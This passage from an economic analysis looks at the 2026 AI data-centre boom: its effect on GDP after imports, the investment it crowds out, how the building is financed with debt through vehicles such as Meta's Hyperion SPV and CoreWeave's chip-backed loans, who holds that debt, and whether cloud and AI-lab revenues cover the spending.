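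About half of the growth in business investment came from computers and similar equipment, before counting software or buildings. Some of those computers went into ordinary offices. Goldman's forecast for 2027 implies a similar share, with AI, excluding semiconductors, supplying 4.3 percentage points of 8% growth in business investment. Investment in industrial equipment also rose at a 24.7% rate in the third quarter, so AI was not the only source of growth.

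Imports cancelled nearly all of the direct gain to GDP. In Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026), the economist Menzie Chinn found that investment in computers and software added about as much to growth as imports of computers and semiconductors subtracted. Analysts at the research firm Eyler estimated that imports subtracted about 1.5 points from annualised growth, according to Коммерсантъ's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (2026). The Russian newspaper concluded that AI investment was holding American growth back, but it counted the imports and ignored the investment they went into. Figures like 92% come from the opposite error, counting the investment and ignoring the imports. Chinn adds that few American products could replace these imports, so they probably took few sales from domestic producers.

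A single quarter is a poor guide to how much data centres add to growth. Some buyers imported equipment early to avoid a 15% tariff on polysilicon products, due in December. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) also found, in a Federal Reserve note called *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, that the net contribution varied widely from quarter to quarter. Their measure adds together software, data centres, power facilities and computers, then adjusts for trade.

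The investment and import figures are not independent. The BEA built its first estimate of information-processing investment mainly from import data, according to *A 3.4% GDP print hides a ‘haunted’ housing market* (Lichtenberg, 2026). If the import data miss a shipment of servers, both figures are too low, but the difference between them may still be about right.

### Jobs and the places that depend on construction

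Furman's 0.1-point fall in unemployment equals about 170,000 people in a labour force of roughly 170 million, or about half a million if the effect of the stock-market gain is included. Many of the jobs created directly by building data centres are probably in construction, since most of the domestic money goes there.

Data-centre construction jobs are concentrated around the building sites. Suppose a county has 20,000 workers and 3,000 of them work on a data-centre site. When the site is finished, the county could lose 15% of its jobs, though the national unemployment rate would hardly move. Many of the electricians and pipefitters would normally travel to the next site, but they couldn't do so if companies stopped building everywhere at once.

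### What the boom crowds out

Crowding out happens when one kind of spending takes workers, materials or credit that others would have used. It is more likely when few workers are idle. New claims for unemployment benefit averaged 197,000 a week in October 2026, the lowest since 1969.

According to Furman, private investment other than data centres and their equipment fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. Adjusted for construction costs, spending on business construction other than data centres and power fell 13% over the past year. Factory building fell 22%, and offices and warehouses 13% each. Baker reports that businesses in several parts of the country cannot find construction workers, which he blames partly on deportations. AI cannot fully explain these declines, since factory building had been unusually high after the government began subsidising chip plants, and many offices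 have stood half empty since the pandemic.

Memory chip prices give clearer evidence because they reflect the extra demand directly. AI servers need large amounts of memory, and two Korean companies, Samsung and SK Hynix, make about 70% of the world's supply of the main type. Computer prices had been falling for decades before the boom, but in the third quarter they rose at a 13.1% annual rate, according to Baker. Liberty Street Economics (2026), the New York Fed's research blog, found that AI demand was also raising the price of consumer electronics. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judged that higher prices for software and for goods that data centres need had raised overall inflation.

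The effect on power is harder to measure. Liberty Street Economics lists power grids and specialised labour among the things AI companies are spending heavily on, and says this spending is adding to cost pressures. Spending on power construction rose 6%, the main exception to the fall in other business construction, and Furman thinks some of that is for data centres. Households may not notice if the new power stations and lines serve only data centres, but everyone's bills rise if utilities spread the cost over all their customers or run short of capacity.

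Credit could affect more people than any of these. Long-term interest rates in rich countries have risen by about one percentage point since early 2026. Jan Hatzius, Goldman's chief economist, partly blames government deficits and AI-linked borrowing, and estimates the rise will cost a cumulative 0.6% of GDP if it lasts. If AI caused a third of the rise, its share of the cost would be 0.2% of GDP, most of what Furman thinks data-centre building has added. But Baker doubts AI caused most of the rise in American rates, and thinks they may have risen because investors expect the Fed to keep its rate higher for now.

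Mortgage rates reached 7.32% in October, and housing investment has fallen in six of the last seven quarters. Brainard (2025) described this kind of imbalance in *Artificial Intelligence Structural Shifts and Monetary Policy*, before most of the rise in rates. A booming industry that needs a lot of capital makes finance more expensive for others, so the economy can grow while hiring stays weak.

Crowding out makes the boom less valuable than it looks, but it would also soften a bust. If data-centre building fell, some of the housing and factory projects it had displaced might go ahead, provided the Fed was willing to cut interest rates. Consumer prices were 3.8% higher in October than a year earlier, and Goldman still expected the Fed to raise its rate in December.

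### How large a reversal could be

Growth would slow even if data-centre building levelled off rather than fell. Hatzius expects AI's boost to growth to peak in late 2026 or early 2027, even though Goldman forecasts that AI spending will rise from over $900 billion a year at the end of 2026 to $1.4 trillion a year by the end of 2027. Spending is on course to reach 1.6% of GDP above trend by the end of 2026. If it stays there, Furman's model gives a gain in GDP of about 0.45% by the end of 2028. If it keeps rising by 0.5% of GDP a year, the gain is about 0.7%, so a later fall in spending could reduce GDP by more.

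Suppose instead that spending fell all the way back to its old trend from its third-quarter level of 1.3% of GDP above it. At 2026 prices:

Fall in spending ≈ $440 billion a year  
Fall in imports = 0.75 × 440 ≈ $330 billion  
Direct loss to American GDP = 440 − 330 ≈ $110 billion, or 0.3%

In Furman's model, a reversal of both the building and the share-price gains would lower growth by about half a percentage point in the first year and a quarter of a point in the second, well short of a recession. Foreign suppliers would lose three times as much as American producers. These suppliers include chip factories in Taiwan and South Korea and the server plants in Mexico and Vietnam that supply much of the equipment.

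A company that borrows $100 billion for data centres may spend $75 billion of it on foreign equipment, but it still owes its lenders the full $100 billion.

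## How much of the building is paid for with debt, and who would bear the losses?

During 2026 technology companies ran short of the cash that had paid for the first years of the AI boom, and they began to borrow heavily. In 2025 Morgan Stanley expected debt to cover about two fifths of the cost of new data centres, though nobody has an exact figure. If AI revenue disappoints, the shareholders of a few very rich companies would probably take most of the early losses, because those companies have promised to pay for so much capacity whether they need it or not. Lenders to smaller firms have less protection, and some investors who think they hold many different loans are relying on the same few customers.

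### When cash stopped covering the bill

Amazon's operations brought in about $42 billion in the third quarter of 2026, which paid for only a little over half of its $78.7 billion in capital spending. Yet its operating margin was the highest in its history, as Jadeja (2026) pointed out in *Amazon Just Delivered a Record-Breaking Quarter*.

A year earlier, Amazon (2025) had reported positive free cash flow of $14.8 billion over twelve months. Since then its yearly operating cash flow has grown by $37.6 billion, or 29%, while its yearly spending on property and equipment has grown by $94.8 billion:

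Free cash flow, year to September 2026 = 14.8 + 37.6 − 94.8 = −$42.4 billion

Most of the decline came in a single quarter. Amazon (2026) had reported a deficit of only $7.6 billion for the twelve months to June. Its second-quarter profit included $53.4 billion of other pre-tax income, mainly from its stake in Anthropic, but gains on shares it has not sold provide no cash for construction.

Alphabet's free cash flow was negative in the third quarter too. Companies can close such gaps by spending their savings or selling new shares, but the group as a whole has increasingly turned to bonds. Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, economists at the Bank for International Settlements, had already noted this shift in their January 2026 paper, *Financing the AI boom: from cash flows to debt*.

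The Federal Reserve's Financial Stability Report of November 2026 has a new section, "Leverage in the Data Center Buildout", on the growth of this debt. Lichtenberg (2026) gives the main figures in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*. Borrowers issued more than $680 billion of debt tied to advanced computing in 2026 up to October, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023. Advanced computing made up about 31% of the investment-grade debt (the kind rating agencies consider fairly safe) issued by companies outside finance, up from less than 6% in 2023. Outstanding public debt tied to advanced computing came to more than $1.1 trillion, and private loans would add to that.

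The Fed had been less worried about tech companies' borrowing at the start of the year. In February, *Fed staff are more worried about stock prices than tech debt* (Ma, 2026) reported that the Fed's staff economists were not especially concerned about it, although Google had just sold a 100-year bond.

### What share of the cost do lenders cover?

Lenders cannot be paying for nearly all AI spending, because the combined free cash flow of the four largest builders was still positive over the year to September. New debt came to $680 billion in ten months, while spending is heading for a rate of over $900 billion a year, but some of the new bonds will pay for construction in later years, and some may replace old debt.

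Morgan Stanley estimated that the hyperscalers' extra computing would need about $2.9 trillion of investment from 2025 to 2028, with roughly 60% coming from equity (shareholders' money and the companies' own cash) and 40% from debt. Van Nieuwerburgh breaks the debt down into about $800 billion of private credit, $200 billion of corporate debt and $150 billion of structured finance, or $1.15 trillion in all.

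Corporate borrowing has since far exceeded that forecast. According to *美联储重磅报告：AI推高股票估值*, from the Chinese financial outlet Yicai (2026), investment-grade technology companies issued most of the $680 billion. Even half of it would be $340 billion, well over the $200 billion that Morgan Stanley expected in four years. The Fed's definition may be wider than Morgan Stanley's, but it looks as if the rich companies are doing more of the borrowing themselves than analysts expected, which makes the debt larger but also safer.

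An overall split of 60 to 40 can hide much heavier borrowing on some parts of a site. Van Nieuwerburgh puts the cost of a typical 200-megawatt AI campus at $8.2 billion: $2.2 billion for the data centre itself, $0.4 billion for power infrastructure and $5.6 billion for computing equipment. The technology company often buys the equipment with its own money, while an outside owner borrows 70 to 80% of the cost of the rest. At 75%, the debt would be:

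Debt = 0.75 × (2.2 + 0.4) = $1.95 billion, or 24% of the whole campus

The campus as a whole has modest debt, but the owner of the buildings would lose its entire investment if their value fell by a quarter.

The table combines the Fed's figure for new issuance with rough sizes for other kinds of debt from Chicago Booth's *Money turning into pixels*. The categories may overlap, so the rows do not add up to a total. Asset-backed securities are bonds repaid from a pool of rents or loans.

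| Type of debt | Estimated size | Who loses money before the lenders do |
|---|---|---|
| Bonds of large technology companies | Most of the $680 billion issued in 2026 | The company's shareholders |
| Loans for particular data centres | About $250 billion | The site's owner, and any tenant or guarantor that must cover a shortfall |
| Private credit | About $200 billion, a rough estimate | The owners of the business or site that borrowed |
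| Asset-backed securities | About $60 billion | Investors in the lowest-ranking slices |
| Neocloud loans secured on chips and other assets | About $35 billion | The neocloud's shareholders |

Loans for particular data centres also tend to fall due much sooner than large companies' bonds, so their owners have to find new lenders more often.

### Why $3 trillion of promises is not $3 trillion of debt

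The Fed also counted obligations that companies do not report as debt. Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle had signed more than $1 trillion of leases that had not yet begun, and had made more than $2 trillion of other commitments. These were take-or-pay contracts, which require a company to pay for capacity whether or not it uses it, and residual value guarantees, which require it to make up the difference if an asset is worth less than an agreed sum at a set date.

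Michael Barr, a Fed governor, called the combined $3 trillion a "potential maximum nominal value". The seven companies' on-balance-sheet debt was much smaller, and Barr expected it to pass $800 billion before the end of the year. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026) reports that it had done so by mid-year.

It would be wrong to add the two figures and conclude that the companies owe $3.8 trillion. The Fed did not discount the commitments, so a dollar due in 2040 counts the same as a dollar due tomorrow. A bond's principal, by contrast, is already a sum in today's money. If companies paid $1 trillion of rent in equal amounts over 15 years, its present value at a discount rate of 6% would be:

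Present value = (1,000/15) × (1/1.06 + 1/1.06² + … + 1/1.06¹⁵) ≈ $650 billion

The present value would be lower still if the rent did not start for another two years.

Companies may also never have to pay some of the commitments. Nvidia's largest guarantee, of up to $105 billion at a campus SB Energy is developing in Ohio, requires payment only if a tenant becomes insolvent or fails to make good a missed payment. The guarantee takes effect as each lease starts and shrinks over 20 years, according to *How to Read an AI Headline* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026).

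Adding AI debt to commitments can also count the same money twice. When a technology company signs a lease, a developer can borrow against the future rent to pay for construction. The loan is then counted as debt and the rent as a commitment, although the rent will repay the loan.

Cape Fear Advisors reconstructed the $3 trillion total from the seven companies' filings and found that only about 4% of it was guarantees for other companies. The rest was mostly the companies' own leases and orders. The total is therefore less alarming as a measure of their exposure to weak borrowers. But the other 96% is a firmer commitment, because a company has to pay its own lease in all circumstances, whereas it pays a guarantee only if something goes wrong.

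The seven companies' spending commitments are a bigger burden than their debt. Interest at 5% on $800 billion of debt would cost them a total of $40 billion a year, and Amazon's operations alone brought in $168.3 billion over the last twelve months. The commitments would cost about $300 billion a year if paid evenly over ten years. The companies would get computing capacity in return, but in a glut they might not be able to sell it for what they had paid.

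Technology companies' commitments to lease unfinished data centres would slow a fall in construction, as shareholders' obligations to pay further instalments on their shares did in Britain's railway mania. The companies could not simply cancel, so builders and their suppliers would keep some of their income while the technology companies took the loss.

### Meta's campus in Louisiana

The Hyperion data centre in Richland Parish, Louisiana, shows how a large company can use a site without reporting the debt that finances it. Meta began building the site in December 2024 as the sole owner. In October 2025 it sold 80% of the equity to funds run by Blue Owl, an investment firm, for about $2.5 billion. The joint owners put the site into a special-purpose vehicle called Beignet, a separate company that owns the project and borrows against it. Beignet then sold $27.3 billion of bonds, equal to around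 90% of the project's value. Meta's own debt was 25% of its book value at the end of 2025.

The site will supply about 2.06 gigawatts, and the project costs around $30 billion, or $14.6 million per megawatt. That is close to the $13 million per megawatt for buildings and power in Van Nieuwerburgh's typical campus, and far below the $41 million per megawatt with computers included. The bonds therefore seem to pay for the long-lasting parts, and Meta would have to buy most of the chips separately.

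Once the site opens in 2029, Meta will pay rent to Beignet, Beignet will pay its bondholders, and the owners will keep what is left. The bonds pay 6.58%, so interest comes to about $1.8 billion a year at first. According to Schmedders (2026), in *AI's financial engineering could turn a tech bust into a credit crisis*, Van Nieuwerburgh's later draft puts the cash available at $1.12 for every $1 due to lenders. Schmedders calls that margin wafer-thin, and an 11% fall in the cash would use it up. But a thin margin is less worrying when the rent comes from one rich company under contract than from dozens of small tenants who might move out.

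The bondholders want steady payments until the bonds mature in 2049, but Meta does not know how much computing it will need in ten years. The lawyers therefore arranged five consecutive four-year leases. Meta can leave all or part of the site at each renewal, but the owners then sell what it leaves, and Meta must pay any shortfall below a guaranteed minimum price.

Suppose that Meta leaves at the first renewal in 2033, when Beignet still owes $24 billion, and that the guaranteed minimum is also $24 billion. AI demand is weak, so the buyer offers only $10 billion. These sums are invented, but the losses would fall as follows:

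- Meta pays $14 billion, about a tenth of what it plans to spend on new assets in 2026.
- The bondholders get their $24 billion back.
- Blue Owl's investors keep the profits they have already received but lose the $2.5 billion they put in.

The bondholders would lose money only if Meta also could not pay, or if the guaranteed minimum did not cover the debt. So Hyperion transfers very little risk away from Meta. PREA Quarterly's *Where Are They Now?* (2026) observes that investors price the bonds closer to US government debt than to AI.

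Even so, Meta paid extra for the arrangement. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that the interest rate was at least one percentage point higher than on Meta's own bonds, which adds more than $5 billion over the life of the debt. Meta pays this extra interest through higher rent. In return, it keeps the debt out of its accounts. It records neither the later leases nor the guarantee as a liability, although it is certain to owe one or the other. Van Nieuwerburgh thinks Meta wants to protect its high share price, since investors value it more like a software company than a builder of infrastructure.

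Meta used a similar structure for its campus in El Paso, Texas, where funds run by BlackRock own 80% and an SPV called Sopaipilla raised about $12.5 billion. S&P gave Meta's credit rating a negative outlook, meaning it might lower the rating, and then did the same for both SPVs.

### A loan against chips

CoreWeave has no advertising business to fall back on, so its lenders want other security. In 2024 it arranged $7.5 billion of debt from funds run by Blackstone, Magnetar and Carlyle, and from CDPQ, which manages pension money in Quebec. In a typical loan of this kind, CoreWeave signs a contract to supply computing to a customer, and a subsidiary borrows to buy the chips. The lenders have a claim on both the chips and the customer's payments. Those payments cover running costs, interest and principal first, and CoreWeave keeps any surplus.

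A customer that leaves during the contract normally still has to pay, so the lender is relying on the customer's finances at least as much as on CoreWeave's. *The AI Infrastructure Cycle Got an Investment-Grade Rating*, in the investor's newsletter abhcm, attributes the investment-grade rating of one recent CoreWeave loan, DDTL 4.0, to this. PREA Quarterly puts the cost of borrowing for neoclouds like CoreWeave at 14% to 17%, more than twice the rate on Hyperion's bonds.

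A loan becomes riskier once the customer contract behind it ends. Schmedders found that one of CoreWeave's loans runs about 24 months longer than the average customer contract behind it. Suppose the owner of the $100 million cluster from the earlier sections borrows $80 million at 10% and repays it in equal instalments over five years. The customer's payments leave $30 million a year after running costs, but the contract lasts only three years.

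Yearly instalment ≈ $21.1 million  
Debt left after three years ≈ 21.1/1.1 + 21.1/1.1² ≈ $36.6 million

For three years the owner comfortably makes its payments. After that it must find a new customer for three-year-old chips. If it can rent them for $22 million a year, it can still repay the loan. If it gets half the old rent, $15 million, it falls short by about $6 million a year and has to find the money elsewhere in the business. If it finds no customer and can't pay, the lenders may take the chips. Selling them for $15 million would leave the lenders with a loss of over $21 million.

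In the Hyperion example, Meta would bear the fall in value when it left. A neocloud's customer owes nothing more if it leaves at the end of its contract, so the neocloud bears the fall in value first, followed by its lenders. Those lenders also have weaker collateral, because chips lose value much faster than buildings.

CoreWeave depends heavily on Microsoft, which supplied about two thirds of its revenue in 2025. Nvidia provides some insurance through a $6.3 billion deal, agreed in September 2025, to buy CoreWeave's unsold computing capacity until 2032.

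### When the supplier supports the customer

Circular financing can involve guarantees, such as Nvidia's promise to CoreWeave, as well as investments. Nvidia also owns shares in CoreWeave. A simplified version of the loop would work like this:

1. Nvidia buys $2 billion of new shares in a neocloud and promises to buy any computing that it cannot sell.
2. The promise reassures lenders, who lend the neocloud another $6 billion.
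3. The neocloud spends all $8 billion on Nvidia chips.
4. Nvidia records $8 billion of sales, of which $2 billion was its own money.

Critics argue that Nvidia has partly bought its own products. Without its help, the neocloud might have bought fewer chips or none, and investors who take the $8 billion as a sign of demand may pay for still more capacity. PREA Quarterly describes the result as growth that serves as collateral for more growth. Lucent's loans to telecom carriers worked similarly.

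In the companies' defence, suppliers in many industries finance their customers. Carmakers lend to drivers, for example, and people don't take this as a sign of weak demand for cars. Nvidia also has a reason to choose carefully which neoclouds it finances, because it would lose money on one that failed. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, said in October that customers were taking up new AI capacity almost as fast as Amazon installed it, according to D'Innocenzio. If neoclouds find customers that easily, Nvidia will not have to buy much of CoreWeave's unsold capacity.

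The outcome of circular financing depends on whether somebody outside the loop pays. If ordinary businesses rent the neocloud's chips, Nvidia has only helped the neocloud build sooner. But AI labs that are still spending their investors' money also rent much of the capacity, so circular financing probably makes demand look larger than it is, though some of that demand is real.

If AI demand fell, Nvidia would sell fewer chips, its shares in its customers would lose value, and it would have to pay on its guarantees, at about the same time. Yicai reports that chip makers often guarantee the value of chips that their customers put up as collateral. According to its summary of the Fed's report, the chip makers and hyperscalers may be much more exposed to a downturn than their reported liabilities suggest.

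A guarantor that has to pay may at least get computing capacity in return. Google has backed Anthropic's leases on data centres in Kentucky, and Brinsa (2026) notes in *Whoever Cosigns AI's Rent Will Own Its Slowdown* that such a guarantee can also secure rights to the capacity. If Anthropic could not pay, Google might take over computing that it could use itself.

Guarantees also let AI labs commit to far more computing than they could finance alone. Van Nieuwerburgh noted in March that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had a public credit rating, so they were in effect renting the hyperscalers' good credit. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), a case study of Anthropic published in August, concluded that finance was unlikely to be the immediate constraint on the growth of computing for frontier AI. That helps the labs, but it also means that lenders are unlikely to stop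 the boom early if too much is being built.

### Who holds the debt

Bond funds are among the largest holders of data-centre debt. Funds run by Pimco put about $18 billion into the debt for Meta's data centre and, in April 2026, another $10 billion into debt for an Oracle one. By late October, Pimco had cut both positions by about half and made a profit. Other investors now hold the bonds it sold, and it is hard to trace who would lose money if their price fell.

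According to the Fed, high-yield bond funds, life insurers, business development companies (funds that lend to mid-sized firms) and other private lenders hold the riskier slices of developers' debt. Ordinary savers own some of it too, through mutual funds. One Fidelity fund held about $40 million of CoreWeave's convertible bonds in August, more than 1.6% of its portfolio.

Private credit funds can usually absorb losses better than banks, because they rely less on borrowed money and their investors cannot all withdraw at once. A presentation from Columbia Business School estimates that private credit in data centres totals $200 billion to $250 billion. But it also estimates that the five largest lenders account for 60 to 70% of the private credit market. If one of them stopped lending, many developers would lose a likely source of their next loan.

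Life insurers are different because they have promised fixed payments to policyholders and pensioners. According to Yicai's account of the Fed's report, leverage at the largest life insurers was historically high, so a small percentage loss on their investments would do more damage to their capital than usual.

The largest American banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to large technology firms, data-centre developers, AI-related SPVs, private credit vehicles and utilities. Much of it must be to companies that are very unlikely to default. A 5% loss would come to about $50 billion. That would be painful, but it should not threaten most of the banks, because their capital is near record levels by regulators' measures. American mortgage lenders had much thinner capital in 2008.

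Banks can lose money on private credit loans. When a bank lends to a private credit fund that lends to a developer, the fund's investors take the first losses and the bank takes the next ones. Van Nieuwerburgh also worries about lenders who make loans to sell them, since they have less reason to check the loans. He cites early evidence from Pedro Gete and Amparo Mercader that data-centre mortgage lending is moving towards this practice.

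Barr warned that this complexity could make a sell-off worse, because "it is hard to know where risk resides". An investor who can't tell which funds hold the bad loans may withdraw from all of them.

### Rich borrowers and the same few tenants

One reason for calm is that hyperscalers and other highly rated technology companies owe most of this year's new debt. The hyperscalers have large and growing businesses outside AI and can afford the interest. Alphabet and Amazon are in a far stronger position than the American railway companies that failed after 1873. AI borrowing has also not yet made American business as a whole more indebted. Yicai reports that business debt was still falling gradually relative to GDP, though it remained in the top quarter of its historical range.

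The guarantees also tend to direct losses towards the companies best able to bear them. In the Hyperion example, Meta could write off $14 billion and still pay its staff and its other lenders. A fall in its share price would not by itself force a bank to stop lending. Van Nieuwerburgh judged it too early to conclude that AI infrastructure posed the same sort of risk to the financial system as past credit booms.

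The more worrying reading is that investors may believe they have spread their risk when they have not. An insurer that holds ten bonds, each with a 2% chance of defaulting in a given year, would expect the same average loss whether or not the bonds were connected. The chance of a disaster is very different:

Ten unrelated borrowers: chance that three or more default ≈ 0.09%  
Ten bonds that all depend on one tenant: chance that all ten default = 2%

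Real bonds fall between these extremes, but losses on AI debt are more likely to come together than the variety of borrowers suggests. Meta stands behind both Beignet and Sopaipilla, Microsoft is CoreWeave's main customer, and the hyperscalers depend on a small number of AI labs for much of their new business. An investor could own a bond from an SPV, a stake in a private credit fund and shares in a data-centre landlord, and lose money on all three for the same reason.

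Share prices already show some of this. Van Nieuwerburgh found that a 10% fall in the American stock market tended to go with a fall of about 5% in the shares of listed data-centre landlords in earlier years, and about 10% in recent years. The landlords' shares also now follow shares outside AI as closely as they follow AI shares, so they offer investors little protection when the rest of a portfolio falls.

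Schmedders argues that the trouble could spread even if no large company defaulted. If a few technology companies merely cut their spending plans, investors could mark down all the debt that depended on that spending, and lenders might refuse to finance new projects or renew old loans. According to Schmedders, the European Central Bank also warned in November that AI debt ties parts of the financial system together, so a loss of confidence could reduce the value of several investments at once and make new projects harder to finance.

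The owners of leased sites would probably lose money before the hyperscalers did. Hyperscalers own many data centres and rent others. Van Nieuwerburgh notes that when they need less computing, they have a reason to fill their own buildings first and leave the rented ones as the leases expire. A landlord without a guarantee like Meta's could then lose its only tenant, even if that tenant could still pay the rent.

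## Are the promised returns arriving?

Customers are paying far more for computing than they did a year ago. The three largest cloud companies added about $157 billion to their annualised revenue in the year to September 2026. On a rough calculation, that is more than enough to justify what the industry spent in 2025. But much of the increase came from two AI labs, and one of them, OpenAI, spends more than twice what its customers pay it. The cloud companies are also spending much more in 2026, so their revenue has to keep growing quickly to cover the cost.

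### What $100 billion has to earn

Suppose a company spends $100 billion on data centres: $60 billion on chips that earn money for five years, and $40 billion on buildings and power equipment that earn for 20. Its lenders and shareholders require a return of 10% a year. To reach a BCR of exactly 1, the assets must earn the following each year, after running costs:

Chips: 60 / (1/1.1 + … + 1/1.1⁵) = 60 / 3.79 ≈ $15.8 billion  
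Buildings and power: 40 / (1/1.1 + … + 1/1.1²⁰) = 40 / 8.51 ≈ $4.7 billion  
Total ≈ $20.5 billion

If running costs take 30% of revenue, the company needs 20.5 / 0.7, or about $29 billion of revenue a year.

The 60/40 split is close to Alphabet's 65/35. A return of 10% lies between the 6.58% on the bonds for Meta's Louisiana campus and the 14% to 17% that neoclouds pay to borrow. The figure for running costs is the weakest. Running Carpinelli and colleagues' rack costs less than 3% of its advertised rent, but a cloud company also pays engineers, salespeople and software developers. The calculation ignores tax and assumes the machines are busy from the first day at a rent that never falls. The table changes one assumption at a time.

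| Change to the assumptions | Revenue needed each year per $100 billion |
|---|---|
| None | $29 billion |
| Running costs take 10% of revenue | $23 billion |
| Running costs take 50% of revenue | $41 billion |
| Investors require 7% | $26 billion |
| Investors require 15% | $35 billion |
| Chips stand idle for the first of their five years | $36 billion |
| Revenue from the chips falls 20% a year | $39 billion in the first year |

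A shorter life for the chips would also raise the figure.

Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend a combined $730 billion or so in 2026, based on the midpoints of their guidance. That spending would need about $214 billion of revenue a year, at $29.3 billion for each $100 billion spent. This estimate is rough because the total includes some spending unrelated to AI and excludes Oracle and the neoclouds.

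If the four went on spending $730 billion a year, each year's data centres would add $214 billion to the annual amount needed. After five years, that amount would be over $1 trillion. It would then rise more slowly, because many of the new chips would replace worn-out ones.

### What the cloud companies earn

*AWS Vs. Microsoft Azure Vs. Google Cloud Q3 Earnings Face-Off* (Haranas, 2026) gives the third-quarter revenue of the three largest cloud businesses, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud.

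| | Third quarter 2025 | Third quarter 2026 | Growth | 2026 figure, annualised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | $33.0 billion | $46.0 billion | 39% | $184 billion |
| Azure | $22.4 billion | $33.2 billion | 48% | $133 billion |
| Google Cloud | $15.2 billion | $30.7 billion | 103% | $123 billion |
| Total | $70.6 billion | $109.9 billion | 56% | $440 billion |

The increase of $39.3 billion in a quarter comes to $157 billion a year. These three companies, with Meta and Oracle, spent a little over $400 billion on capital in 2025, spending that requires about $117 billion of new revenue. So the three companies' cloud revenue has grown by more than all five needed, before counting what Google and Meta earn by using AI in their own products. This comparison overstates AI's contribution, because ordinary storage and computing supplied some of the growth.

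Profit margins point the same way. A company at break-even in the $100 billion example would record $14 billion of depreciation a year, so its operating profit would be:

29.3 − 8.8 − 14 = $6.5 billion, or 22% of revenue

AWS made an operating profit of 39% of its revenue in the third quarter and Google Cloud made 36%. Of each extra dollar of revenue since the year before, both kept almost half as operating profit. (Microsoft does not report Azure's profit separately.)

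Part of this comes from older services that were already very profitable. Amazon's Andy Jassy said that AI margins were improving quickly and were well ahead of those of the older cloud services at the same stage (Millward, 2026, *Amazon Q3 Earnings*). That suggests AI still earns lower margins than the rest of AWS, though Amazon gave no figure. Depreciation will also rise as data centres now under construction open.

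Google's growth includes hardware sales, which the other two hardly have. Thomas Kurian, who runs Google Cloud, told investors that sales of complete TPU systems were a "meaningful contributor" to its growth (Haranas, 2026, *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’*). Customers pay once for a machine they buy but every month for one they rent. Google may need to keep finding buyers to hold its revenue at this level, so multiplying the quarter's revenue by four could overstate its annual revenue.

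Profit also depends on who owns the machines. Jassy said that a cloud company's operating margin is about 35 percentage points lower when it rents from neoclouds than when it leases data centres long term. Amazon owns or leases most of its capacity, while Alphabet has been renting some from competitors, so Alphabet makes less profit on the same revenue.

To justify the $590 billion they plan to spend in 2026, Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft need $173 billion of new revenue, or 39% of what their cloud businesses earn now. Those businesses grew 56% in the past year, and Amazon expects AWS to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. If the three companies then spent $800 billion in 2027, they would need another $235 billion, or 38% growth from the higher base. They can meet these targets for a few years, but their growth can't slow much while their spending keeps rising.

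### Promised revenue and borrowed customers

Cloud companies also point to their backlogs, the value of signed contracts they have yet to fulfil. AWS had a backlog of $578 billion in the third quarter, more than double that of a year before, according to 华尔街见闻's *现金流“烧穿了”！* (2026), a Chinese account of Amazon's call with investors. That backlog equals about three years of AWS's current sales. Google Cloud's backlog was already $155 billion in September 2025, according to Constellation Research's *Google Cloud Q3 revenue surges 34% as backlog hits $155 billion*. Bishop (2026) adds in *Amazon earnings preview* that customers have booked AWS's capacity for all of 2026 and most of 2027.

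Neither American railway companies before 1873 nor most of the carriers that laid fibre in the 1990s had such contracts. But a backlog still depends on customers being able to pay. *Dead Money* (Zitron, 2026) cites analysts' estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic supply more than 70% of the AI revenue of Amazon, Microsoft and Google, so the two labs' finances matter almost as much as the builders' own.

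Adding up AI companies' revenues can count the same money twice. If a law firm pays an AI lab $100 and the lab pays a cloud company $70 for computing, the two companies report $170 of revenue, but only $100 came from the law firm. Contracts can be counted twice too, because a lab's agreement to buy computing appears as a commitment in its own accounts and as backlog in the cloud company's. Nvidia's sales are not evidence of returns, because they are costs to the companies building the data centres. It sold $75.2 billion of data-centre products in one quarter in early 2026, as *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* notes, and the buyers have yet to earn that back.

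Once the double counting is gone, what remains is the money from final customers. Anthropic and OpenAI together earn about $118 billion a year at their latest rates. The spending of 2025 and 2026 needs about $330 billion a year:

117 + 214 = $331 billion

Customers of the two labs therefore supply a little over a third of it. The rest has to come from companies that rent the machines directly, from smaller labs, from ordinary cloud services, and from the extra advertising that Google and Meta sell because of AI. Nobody outside Google and Meta can measure that extra advertising well.

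### Anthropic's growth and its commitments

Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to the share-sale filing cited by Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. The increase is $62 billion at an annual rate, more than half the revenue required by 2025's data-centre construction, and it came from one company that had hardly any revenue two years earlier.

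Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth slowed from about 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Percentage growth normally slows as a company gets bigger, but the amount of revenue Anthropic added also fell, from about $6.8 billion to $5.4 billion. Operating expenses rose from $10.6 billion to $17.5 billion, and an operating profit of $974 million became a loss of $567 million. About $2 billion of the expenses came from matching employees' donations to charity and involved no cash. Excluding the matched donations and pay in shares, Anthropic's adjusted operating margin was 15%, down from 19% in the second quarter. It blamed the fall mainly on computing bought at short notice, which costs it much more than computing under long contracts.

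To escape those prices, Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that this total excludes another estimated $150 billion to $175 billion in computing payments. Spread evenly over ten years, as an illustration, the $895 billion would cost about $90 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue is running at $68 billion a year. If it grew by 10% a quarter for the next year, far more slowly than it has been growing, it would reach about $100 billion a year, enough to cover the payments but little else.

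Anthropic also had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and it raised about $81 billion more by selling shares to the public in November. So it could keep paying through several years of disappointing sales, though probably not for the whole contract.

### OpenAI's stall

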